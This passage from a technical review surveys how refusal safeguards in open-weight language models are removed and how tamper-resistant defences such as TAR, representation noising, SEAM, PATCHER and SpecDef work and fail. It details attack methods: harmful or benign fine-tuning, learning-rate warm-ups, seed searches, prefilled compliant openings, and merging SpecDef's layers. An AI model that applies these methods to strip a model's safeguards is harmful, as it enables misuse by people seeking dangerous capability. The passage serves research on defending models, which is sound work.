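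The study may have underestimated what attackers could do, because the training data was limited and the model had only basic tools. Its conclusion also concerns a model from 2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and found that removing safeguards exposed much more dangerous ability in the larger ones. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually reach a high level of risk even if each one adds little.

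### What is known about newer models

Tests on other released models are consistent with OpenAI's result. Hossain and colleagues removed refusals from all 21 models in their main tests, and early trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters suggest that larger models are just as vulnerable.

There is less public evidence on the largest recent models. British and US government institutes tested Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, shortly before its planned open-weight release in July 2026, but their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), focused on how well the model could hack. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot had removed hacking data before publishing the weights of a later version, a precaution that is most useful if refusals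 can be removed.

Once one person has removed a model's refusals and uploaded the altered version, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

### Losing refusals by accident

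Qi and colleagues also found that training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety, though less than training on harmful examples did. They suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might conflict with that training.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) investigated what a model loses when fine-tuning weakens its refusals. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The effect depended on the type of data. One Llama model originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. It began to list the steps after training on general instructions and helpful replies, but still refused after the same amount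 of training on maths problems.

A model whose refusal has weakened may no longer recognise harmful requests, or it may recognise them and answer anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues fitted a simple statistical test, called a probe, to each original model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions at two points in the text.

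At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions. Given one harmful and one harmless request, it ranked the harmful one higher at least 99.8 percent of the time, even in a version that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. The second point comes just before the model's reply, after a few markers that the chat software adds. There, the versions that had lost refusals kept a median of 38 percent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87 percent in the others. The requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

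The probe's task was probably easier than it would be in ordinary use, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, the versions with weakened refusals kept 84 percent of the separation at the end of the request. A probe also only shows that information is present in the activations, so Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change before the reply causes the loss of refusal.

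Guo and colleagues have some evidence about why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal. They copied activations between a safety-trained model and a version fine-tuned on such data, and found that the last layers largely controlled whether the model refused. In the fine-tuned version, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger.

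In one set of tests, training on 100 harmless examples raised compliance with harmful requests from almost nothing to as much as 85.7 percent, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 percent. Randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as those selected for conflicting most with the safety training, so a few unusual examples can't be the whole explanation. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting the model's reply with the opening of a refusal halved the number of harmful answers without any training, which would be hard to explain if the model had forgotten what to refuse.

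### How much of the model refusal depends on

A model's activations at one layer are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. As described in the first section, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on where this point lies along a single direction.

Later work found a more complicated pattern. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified regions with up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that each had its own direction, typically 53 to 66 degrees from the others. Yet pushing the activations along any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The paper suggests this is because all kinds of refusal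 share a core set of internal features, while other features affect the style of a particular kind.

Five dimensions are still very few compared with thousands. But the later findings mean that removing a single direction may leave other parts of refusal in place.

### What the attacker needs

Removing refusal by fine-tuning requires nothing secret. An attacker needs the model's weights, some examples of the desired behaviour, and a way to check whether the attack worked.

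The developer of a released model publishes its weights. Even keeping them private is not enough to prevent the removal of refusal if the company fine-tunes the model for customers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout the 2023 experiment, but the attack succeeded because OpenAI's own service carried out the training.

The examples are ordinary text in which a reply complies with a request. They don't have to contain the information the attacker wants, as Yang and colleagues' results on new subjects show. They don't have to be openly harmful either. Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with ten examples that encouraged it to put obedience first and contained no explicitly toxic content.

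An attacker can check whether refusal is gone by asking a question the model used to refuse, and can use public tests to check whether its other abilities are intact. Judging whether a technical answer is correct may require an expert, but the developer wasn't keeping that expertise secret either. The attacker also needs computing power and some skill, both of which cost money.

Knowing everything the developer knows would not make refusals much easier to remove, which also suggests that no secret protects them. OpenAI had to remove gpt-oss's refusals by training the model, just as an outsider would. An encrypted message is different because anyone with the key can read it immediately, while anyone without the key may never be able to.

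A developer knows some things that outsiders don't, such as exactly which examples taught the model to refuse. But Lermen and colleagues removed refusal from Meta's released weights without Meta's help, for less than $200 in computing costs. Knowing Meta's secrets could have saved them at most that amount and some of their own time.

### Would it help to hide refusal better?

A developer might reply that nobody has tried hard enough to conceal where refusal is located. This could work against weight editing but not against fine-tuning, which doesn't require the attacker to locate refusal. The training rule shows why. Let L measure how far the model's replies are from the attacker's examples. In its simplest form, each training step changes every weight w by the rule

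- w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step and ∂L/∂w is the weight's gradient. Weights that contribute strongly to refusing the requests in the examples tend to have large gradients, so they change most. The attacker never has to find out which weights those are.

Suppose the developer shuffles the model's neurons so that any published map of refusal becomes useless. Let w now stand for the full list of weights, ∇L(w) for the list of their gradients, and P for the shuffle. The released weights are Pw. The shuffled model computes the same function as the original, so its gradients are the original gradients in shuffled order. One training step therefore gives

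- Pw − η · P∇L(w) = P(w − η · ∇L(w))

The right-hand side is what the attacker would get by fine-tuning the original model and then shuffling it. The same is true after any number of steps, so the two fine-tuned models give the same replies. Rescaling the weights unevenly would change the result, and SpecDef, from the first section, uses such rescaling to slow training. The slowdown comes from the small steps that training then has to take, so it would occur even if the attacker knew exactly where refusal was in the weights.

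The timing of the research also counts against concealment. All three teams removed refusals in 2023, before Arditi and colleagues published their finding about the refusal direction. Users can even remove refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data, so an attacker doesn't need to know where refusal is.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, and each became highly compliant under at least one of their nine attacks, eight of which were forms of fine-tuning. One of these models had been trained to withstand edits aimed at the refusal direction. To prevent fine-tuning by concealment alone, a developer would have to hide the whole computation that the gradients come from, as perfect obfuscation would.

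Hiding refusal's location could still help modestly. Editing requires no training, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that it preserved the quality of the model's answers, whereas fine-tuning could lower it. If hiding the location prevented editing, some attackers would turn to fine-tuning, which takes more work and may give them a slightly worse model.

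## How do tamper-resistant safeguards work, and how long do they hold?

Designers of tamper-resistant safeguards try to make harmful fine-tuning fail, because hiding refusals better does little to prevent it. Before release, they train the model further so that later fine-tuning on harmful examples either makes little progress or leaves the model unusable. Some have reported resistance to thousands of training steps, but most of it disappeared when other researchers repeated the attacks with small changes.

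### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then repeats these steps up to 750 times:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how harmful the attacked copy has become.
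3. Work out which weight changes would make the attacked copy less harmful, and apply them to the original model.
4. Train the original on ordinary text as well, so that it stays useful.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

- λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

In this formula, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is an average over several kinds of attack. L_TR is large when the attacked model is harmful. L_retain is large when the unattacked model does badly on ordinary text, or when its activations on that text drift from their earlier values. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

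TAR takes a shortcut by applying changes worked out on the attacked copy to the original model. An exact calculation would have to trace how every original weight influences all 64 steps of the attack, which would take too much computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so a change that helps the shifted model should also help the original.

Tamirisa and colleagues built one version of TAR to preserve refusals and another to restrict the model's weapons-related knowledge. In the refusal version, L_TR rewards the attacked copy for preferring refusals to harmful replies. In the weapons version, it rewards the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about the next word in weapons-related text. They had also tried maximising the attacker's error, but the model learned to raise the error sharply in the first few steps of an attack and left the later steps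 unaffected.

In their 2024 abstract, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues said that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and they tested attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the conference version, published under the same title in 2025, they wrote "hundreds of steps" in the abstract and used 500-step attacks by default. They also cited a critical re-evaluation of TAR and thanked five of the researchers behind it for useful discussions.

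Even in the conference version, TAR resisted some attacks much less well than its average score suggests. The main test used multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, on which guessing scores 25 percent. An unprotected Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 70.5 percent. With TAR, it scored 28.1 percent before any attack and an average of 35.2 percent after 26 different attacks, compared with an average of 61.3 percent for the best rival method. Six of the attacks raised the TAR model's score above 50 percent, and the most successful raised it to 68 percent. TAR also lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 percent.

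The refusal version was less effective. After five attacks, the protected model complied with an average of 63.9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 percent for the unprotected model.

### Scrambling what the attacker would build on

Representation noising, the 2024 method from the first section, tries to destroy the internal representations of harmful subjects that fine-tuning would otherwise connect to an answer. Its loss function has three parts:

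- L = L_ordinary − α · L_harmful + β · L_noise

L_ordinary is the model's error on ordinary text, which training reduces. L_harmful is its error on harmful text, which training increases because of the minus sign. L_noise compares the model's activations on harmful text with random noise:

- L_noise = KL(activations on harmful text ‖ standard Gaussian noise)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they are the same. If L_noise reached zero at every layer, the activations would follow the same distribution whatever the harmful text was about, so they would contain no information about it that an attacker's training could use.

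The method's designers reported that a protected model still refused over 90 percent of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that an attacker could break the defence by using a high learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more.

### Making harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes a different approach, called SEAM. An attacker can still train the model on harmful examples, but SEAM is designed to make that training damage everything else the model can do.

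Let g_a be the gradient of the model's error on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of its error on harmless ones. One step of an attack moves the weights from θ to θ − η · g_a, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the error on harmless examples changes by about

- −η · |g_a| · |g_b| · cos(g_a, g_b)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If it is negative, the whole expression is positive, so every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. SEAM therefore includes the cosine in the loss that the developer minimises before release:

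- L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_a, g_b)

L_unlearn pushes the model away from harmful replies, so an attacker needs more training steps to reach them and damages the model more in the process. L_refuse trains the model to refuse the same requests. Calculating exactly how to reduce the cosine would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate the change by comparing gradients at slightly different weights.

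Wang and colleagues describe a "no-win situation" for the attacker, in which mild attacks leave the model harmless and strong ones make its performance collapse.

The formula suggests, however, that an attacker can get around this by adding harmless examples to the training data. Unless the two gradients are exactly opposed, some small change to the weights reduces the error on both harmful and harmless examples. If the cosine is −0.9, for instance, a step against an equal mixture of the two gradient directions still reduces the harmful-example error about 22 percent as much as a plain attack step of the same length. This calculation covers only one small step and isn't a test of SEAM, but it suggests that opposing gradients may slow a careful attacker rather than stop one.

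### Why a reshuffle could break the defence

The re-evaluation that Tamirisa and colleagues cited is *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Qi and colleagues attacked the released models protected by TAR and representation noising, using the original designers' code. At first they changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them where the original code had, in effect, kept them in a fixed order. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the shuffle.

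At two of the three learning rates they tried on representation noising, the best of the five runs made the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. They also repeated three attacks on the weapons version of TAR. In the original tests, two had failed completely and the third had raised the model's score only to about 45 percent. With shuffling, the best run of each attack raised the score above 60 percent. Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, likewise found that the same attack on TAR could succeed from some initialisations and fail from others.

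TAR's weakness seems to lie in the first few steps of an attack. Qi and colleagues found that the gradients in those steps were extremely large and that the model's error rose sharply. They suspect that oversized updates broke the model before it could learn anything.

A model with a single weight w shows how this can happen. Suppose its error is 50w², so the gradient is 100w. With a learning rate of 0.03, each step multiplies w by −2. A weight that starts at 1 goes to −2, 4 and −8, and the error grows rapidly. With a learning rate of 0.001, each step multiplies w by 0.9, and the error shrinks steadily. The attacks on TAR used an optimiser that also adjusts the size of each update, so these numbers don't apply to them directly, but a steep starting point can make training fail in much the same way. SpecDef, from the first section, deliberately uses this kind of steepness.

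The seed probably matters because it decides which examples come first, and only some orders get the run past the steep region before the early updates wreck the model. The attacker can also avoid the problem with a warm-up, which starts the learning rate near zero and raises it gradually. Tamirisa and colleagues had tested an attack with a 30-step warm-up. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps and gradually lowered the learning rate afterwards, and the attack then succeeded consistently with about the same amount of computation. TAR's designers had rejected an earlier loss function because it disrupted only the start of an attack, and the finished model appears to have had a similar flaw.

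LoRA fine-tuning had already largely broken TAR in the designers' original experiments. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and it uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. Only two of the 28 attacks used it, so it hardly affected the average result. An attacker who has the weights can keep trying until one attack works, so the worst result matters more than the average.

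Qi and colleagues also found that neither defence had erased the knowledge it was supposed to remove. The first TAR model they tested scored near 25 percent on weapons-related biology questions posed as plain text, but above 45 percent when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later release fixed this, but fine-tuning it on biology text that the developers had meant it to keep still brought back most of the forbidden knowledge. For representation noising, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. If training had erased the information, material that didn't contain it could not have brought it back.

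The protection had serious side effects as well. The later TAR release often gave nonsensical answers to elementary biology questions, and its score on school maths problems fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent. It also complied more often with other kinds of harmful request, rising from 4.3 to 18.8 percent on one standard set.

### Forty attempts at every attack

Qi and colleagues examined two defences closely. TamperBench, described in the previous section, was broader, covering 21 models and nine attacks. For each pairing of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues ran an automated search of 40 trials over the attack's settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. From each pairing, they kept the most harmful result within their usual limit of a 10 percent loss on the test of general ability.

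The harm scores come from StrongREJECT, which rates replies from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. Every model's worst-case score was above 0.74, and unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

The nine attacks varied in strength:

| Kind of tampering | Result |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | Average score of 0.84; the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models |
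| Harmful fine-tuning of all weights | Average score of 0.82 |
| Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | Average score of 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a backdoor | Average score of 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Average score of 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with an altered style | Average score of 0.76 |
| Changing internal representations while the model runs | Fairly mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
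| Harmless fine-tuning, of all weights or with LoRA (two attacks) | Raised harmfulness with little loss of ability |

Jailbreak-tuning combines fine-tuning with jailbreak-style prompts. In the competing-objectives form, the prompts make the model's other goals, such as following instructions, conflict with refusing.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defences, and Hossain and colleagues used the weights released by the defences' designers. The defences were TAR, ReFAT, LAT, circuit breakers and an extension of circuit breakers called CRL. During training, ReFAT simulates the removal of refusal directions, and LAT simulates attacks on the model's activations. Circuit breakers and CRL disrupt the internal processing of harmful content. CRL made harmless fine-tuning somewhat less damaging, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26, but its average under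 malicious attacks was 0.85, the same as for the unprotected model.

TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on the test of general ability, compared with about 45 percent for the unprotected model. Eight percentage points of the loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10 percent cap on lost ability was relative to each model's own starting score, so an attacker only had to keep the TAR model's score at about 16 percent. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from the model already being worse at answering any question.

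Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models themselves and ran the same searches. None resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They didn't test SEAM but did test SDD, a related method meant to make a model's answers deteriorate under harmful training. For two of the three models, the version defended with SDD had an average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended version's.

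Defences did better against weak attacks. In one experiment, the attacker could take at most 64 steps, and only 2 percent of the training data was harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, the score of one Qwen model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a company whose training data accidentally includes a few harmful examples. Against a full-strength attack, the tuned defences still allowed scores of at least 0.82.

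Resisting fine-tuning is only part of the problem. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that models protected by TAR and SEAM also fail against methods simpler than fine-tuning.

### Longer rehearsals

TAR rehearses attacks of 64 steps, whereas a real attacker may take thousands. Longer rehearsals are expensive because TAR simulates new attacks for every update to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which uses each rehearsal many times. It trains a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original for 1,000 steps to minimise

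- α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

L_safe measures how far the model is from giving safe replies to harmful requests. The model learns to give safe replies both with its current weights and with the attacker's change added to them. PATCHER then simulates a new attack and repeats the training, for 15 rounds in total. The simulated attacks take 4,500 steps altogether, while running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million.

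In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned each 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps on a mixture of maths problems and harmful examples. The model with ordinary safety training then complied with 56.0 percent of one set of harmful requests, the PATCHER model with 18.2 percent, and the TAR model with 91.2 percent.

PATCHER's advantage was much smaller when the attacker used harmful examples from a less familiar source. On the same set of requests, compliance was 71.4 percent with PATCHER and 76.1 percent with ordinary safety training. The defence also weakened as the attacker used more examples, and extending rehearsals beyond 300 steps brought diminishing returns. The published figures are averages over five seeds, so an attacker who kept the best of several runs would do better than the average. A 40-trial search like the one in TamperBench would be a more demanding test.

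PATCHER shows that longer rehearsals can help. It also suggests that they may not be enough, because the developer has to guess roughly what the attacker's training will look like.

### What a thousand steps cost

Designers usually report resistance as a number of steps, where each step is one update to the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. The cost of a step depends on the size of the model and the amount of text in the batch. Qi and colleagues estimated that 1,000 steps on a model with 8 billion parameters, using 64 examples per step, took about 8.8 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. Suppose that a graphics processor does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent. Then:

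- Time: (8.8 × 10^17) ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2,200 seconds, or about 37 minutes
- Cost: 2,200 ÷ 3,600 × $3 ≈ $1.83

The speed and the price are round assumptions. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on open models and biological weapons, gives a higher estimate from a test of data filtering: about $200 for 10,000 steps on a model with roughly 7 billion parameters. Scaled by model size, that is about $23 per 1,000 steps for 8 billion parameters. Each step in that test probably used more text, and the essay's assumptions about hardware may have been less favourable.

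| Attack on a model with 8 billion parameters | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 500 steps | $1 | $11 |
| One run of 5,000 steps | $9 | $114 |
| A search of 40 runs, 1,000 steps each | $73 | $914 |

By these estimates, a 5,000-step attack costs at most about $100 more in computing than a 500-step attack. The change from "thousands" to "hundreds" of steps in TAR's abstract greatly weakened the scientific claim, but the difference would save an attacker little money.

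The same arithmetic applies to lucky and unlucky seeds. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p runs on average:

- Expected computing cost = cost of one run ÷ p

A defence that stops four out of five runs makes an attack five times as expensive, which raises the cost of a 1,000-step attack to between $9 and $114.

Like step counts, these figures leave out the attacker's labour, which may cost more than the computing. The essay argues that labour is becoming less of a barrier as AI agents become able to do the engineering. Larger models also cost more per step, but its author knew of no published measurements of whether they take more steps to break.

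A safeguard may also need to last for years after release, while computing gets cheaper. The essay uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI that better hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance by a factor of about 4.2 a year. If that rate continued and applied equally to attacks, a safeguard would have to cost about $740,000 to remove today (4.2³ ≈ 74) to still cost $10,000 to remove in three years. With hardware improvements alone, at a factor of 1.4 a year, it would have to cost about $27,000 today. Both figures are far above the cost of any attack in the table.

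A single step count also doesn't show how the safeguard weakened during fine-tuning. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, monitors a model throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one score. Qi and colleagues cite burglary ratings for safes as an example of a properly limited claim. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable rating for a model would state which attacks it covers, how many attempts the attacker gets and how much they can spend.

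### Did any of these defences depend on a secret?

The methods and code for TAR, representation noising and SEAM are public. All three defences are meant to work against an attacker who has the complete weights, and none has a key that an attacker could steal.

Understanding TAR helped Qi and colleagues somewhat, because they chose the longer warm-up after noticing the early jump in the model's error. But anyone who has the weights can see that jump by plotting the error during an attack, and shuffling the examples had already broken the defence, which required no insight into how it worked. TamperBench's searches also found successful attack settings by trial and error.

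A developer could keep secret which attacks it had trained the model to resist, so that outsiders wouldn't know which learning rates or kinds of data to avoid. Attackers could largely make up for this with a 40-run search. By the estimates above, the secrecy would add between $73 and $914 to their computing costs for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Confidentiality did fail in another sense. Representation noising and the weapons version of TAR were supposed to remove certain knowledge from the model, but the knowledge stayed in the weights in a form that the usual tests missed. People with the weights could still extract it without decoding anything, by training the model a little on harmless text or, for the first TAR model, by changing the question format.

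Safeguards that only preserve refusals have no such knowledge to conceal. The defended models in TamperBench failed because fine-tuning could still reach weights that made the model comply with harmful requests and kept most of its other abilities. Keeping the defence's design secret would not have moved those weights any further from the released ones.

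## Is there an impossibility theorem for resistance to fine-tuning?

Nobody has proved that fine-tuning can remove every safeguard in a released model. The closest result, published by Rosati and colleagues in February 2026, concerns defences that slow further training. They prove that an attacker can undo the enlarged weights such a defence relies on, and they bound how much the attacker must add to the model. The paper also presents a defence of this kind, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), which held up in tests where ten earlier methods failed.

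### Why steep curvature slows training

Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. It was 100 in the previous section's one-weight example, where too high a learning rate made training diverge. For a single weight with curvature L and learning rate η, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηL, so training diverges if η is greater than 2/L.

Steepness in one direction slows training because the model still has to learn in gentler directions. Suppose one weight has a curvature of 10,000 and a second has a curvature of 1. On its own, the second weight would reach its best value in one step with a learning rate of 1. Because of the first weight, the attacker has to lower the learning rate to about 0.0001, and the second weight then needs about 6,900 steps to get halfway to its best value.

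Rosati and colleagues build on a standard bound for well-behaved (convex) problems. Let D be the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker wants, and let ε be the error the attacker will accept. The best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get there in about

- √(2LD²/ε) steps

Multiplying L by 10,000 therefore multiplies this number by 100. The number is a worst case, so a larger L doesn't prove that training a particular model will take that long.

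A defender could also try to trap the attacker's training in a bad local minimum, where every small change makes the error worse. But such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find, and noise in training can move a model out of them. Increasing D doesn't work well either, because a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks, so the remaining option is curvature.

### How SpecDef raises the curvature

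A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, stretching some directions more than others. Its singular values are the stretch factors, and σ₁ is the largest. A network of three weights in a row, which computes c · b · a · x, shows how these factors affect curvature. The slope of the output with respect to a is c · b · x. This slope changes by b · x for each unit of change in c, so a larger b means more curvature.

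Rosati and colleagues prove a version of this for full networks. Let H be the table of all the second derivatives of the error, and suppose part of it is a product of three matrices A, B and C, where B is one of the model's weight matrices. Then

- σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

Here σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the matrices on either side, and the cosines measure how well the stretched directions line up. If they line up badly, the bound guarantees little. SpecDef allows for this by enlarging several singular values in several layers. In the main tests it enlarged 25 in each of five randomly chosen layers, as follows:

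1. Factor the weight matrix W into UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values.
2. Multiply the 25 largest by a number α, such as 10,000, to get a new matrix W′.
3. Insert an extra layer after W′ that divides the same directions by α, so that the two layers together compute exactly what W did.

In the small network, suppose b is 3. SpecDef replaces it with 30,000 and adds a new weight, d = 0.0001, right after it. The output is the same, but it is now extremely sensitive to changes in d. Adding 0.0001 to d doubles the output, whereas adding 0.0001 to the original b would have changed it by about 0.003 percent.

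An attacker can try to keep training stable by using a very low learning rate, but many language models stop learning below about 0.000001 because the updates are too small to have any effect. SpecDef is designed to make training unstable at every learning rate above that.

### SpecDef against earlier defences

The main comparison measured how many steps a model needed to reach 60 percent on multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. All the language models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, except one that its developers had trained from scratch on filtered data. The table shows some of the results. ELM, RMU, GradDiff and NPO are unlearning methods.

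| Defence | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 steps | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | Not reached in 510 | 30 | 23 |
| Representation noising | Not reached in 510 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 46 |
| GradDiff | Not reached in 510 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | Not reached in 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | Not reported | Not reached in 510 | 126 |
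| SpecDef, α = 10,000 | Model collapsed | Model collapsed | Model collapsed |

Most of the earlier defences look strong in the first column, but raising the learning rate defeated all of them. The SpecDef model, which had also been treated with ELM, broke down within about ten steps at every learning rate. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success for the defence, since a broken model is useless to an attacker. Before any attack, SpecDef changed scores on general tests by no more than about one percentage point, even when α was a billion.

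Muon, the most effective of the three curvature-adapting optimisers tested, still failed once α reached 100,000. In image generation, SpecDef stopped a model from relearning to produce nudity, while an earlier defence called IMMA only reduced the number of such images.

The result for refusal was less clear-cut. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate took 293 steps to make the model comply with harmful requests. With α at 10,000, the model reached a similar level of harmfulness in an average of 13 steps, though at least one of the three runs collapsed. Every run collapsed at every learning rate only when α was a million. A multiplier that is too small can therefore help the attacker, because it makes the gradients larger without making training unstable.

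Rosati and colleagues used this to attack other researchers' defences. A model protected by representation noising had resisted 510 fine-tuning steps at a low learning rate, but after they applied SpecDef to 20 layers with α at only 10, it failed in 26 steps.

### The theorem that limits it

An attacker can reverse the enlargement by spreading a large stretch over several layers. Suppose the largest singular value in the defended layers is M and the defence covers n layers. By adding at most (k − 1) · n linear layers, the attacker can reduce the largest singular value to

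- M^(1/k)

without changing the model's outputs. With one extra layer, the attacker splits a stretch of M into r and M/r. The larger of the two is as small as possible when both equal √M. With k layers in place of one, each does an equal share of the stretching.

For example, take M = 10,000, n = 5 and k = 4. The attacker adds (4 − 1) × 5 = 15 layers, and the largest singular value falls to 10, since 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. If the defender had used M = 100 million instead, the attacker would need k = 8 and 35 extra layers to reach 10. Squaring the defender's multiplier only slightly more than doubles the number of added layers.

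In a test with one defended layer in the Llama model, adding one layer overcame a multiplier of 100,000, and the model relearned the biology material in 130 steps. Adding three layers overcame a multiplier of a billion, and relearning took 30 steps. The attack took more memory and computation when SpecDef covered every layer, because even moderate stretches multiply from one layer to the next. In a model with 360 million parameters, undoing SpecDef made the defended model about four times as large for a multiplier of 100,000 and ten times as large for 10 million. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

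That is an obstacle for someone with one small graphics card, but not for a well-funded attacker. If a tenfold increase in size made each step ten times as expensive, the previous section's 1,000-step attack would cost about $18 to $230, up from about $2 to $23.

### What the theorem covers

Rosati and colleagues also prove that, in standard networks, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. The theorem would matter little if a defender could do so some other way. They assume that inputs have a bounded size and that the parts between the weight matrices, such as activation functions, can't magnify small changes very much. Both assumptions are reasonable for current language models.

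They conclude in the main text that the attack works against any method that maximises training time. Their claim in the appendix is more cautious, and the evidence supports it. In the earlier defences they examined, no singular value exceeded about 15, much the same as in an undefended model. Those defences seem to slow training by making the error surface unusually flat in the directions that matter for harmful examples. They accept in the appendix that the theorem does not rule out such defences as a class, although ordinary fine-tuning had already defeated the ones they examined.

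A defence can also increase the memory and computation needed for each training step, rather than the number of steps. DLR-Lock, described earlier, replaces parts of the model with chains of thin layers. Sakamoto and colleagues tried chains of between 1 and 142 layers and found that all resisted fine-tuning about equally well. The resistance therefore seems to come from the mismatch between the new parts and the ones they replace, while longer chains mainly add to the memory and computation that training needs. They report that DLR-Lock withstood attackers who knew how it worked, but their evidence is experimental and they have no theorem to support it.

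The analysis excludes attackers with the resources to train a new model or distil the released one. It also covers only attacks that use training. Kuo and colleagues instead attacked models protected by TAR and SEAM by editing out the refusal direction or by writing the opening of a compliant reply for the model to continue. Between 16 and 96 percent of these attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the test. SpecDef does not protect against a prewritten opening, because it deliberately leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

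### Merging the layers back

An attacker who knows about SpecDef can undo it without using the theorem. The extra layer sits directly after the enlarged one, so multiplying their two matrices gives back the original. In the small network, this means replacing 30,000 and 0.0001 with their product, 3. The attack needs one matrix multiplication per defended layer, with no data and no training.

Freezing the pair and training the rest of the model should also work. The two frozen layers together compute the same function as the original layer, so the other weights get the same gradients as they would in the original model.

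Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef isn't secure, because an attacker could combine the layers. It would need concealment to survive an informed attacker, so removal resistance here depends on confidentiality. They didn't try to build a stealthier version, because their theorem gives an attack that works even if the layers can't simply be combined. Concealment would also be difficult, since anyone can calculate a matrix's singular values, and a value of 10,000 is conspicuous in a model where the others are below 15. The defender can't disguise the large value without losing the curvature it creates.

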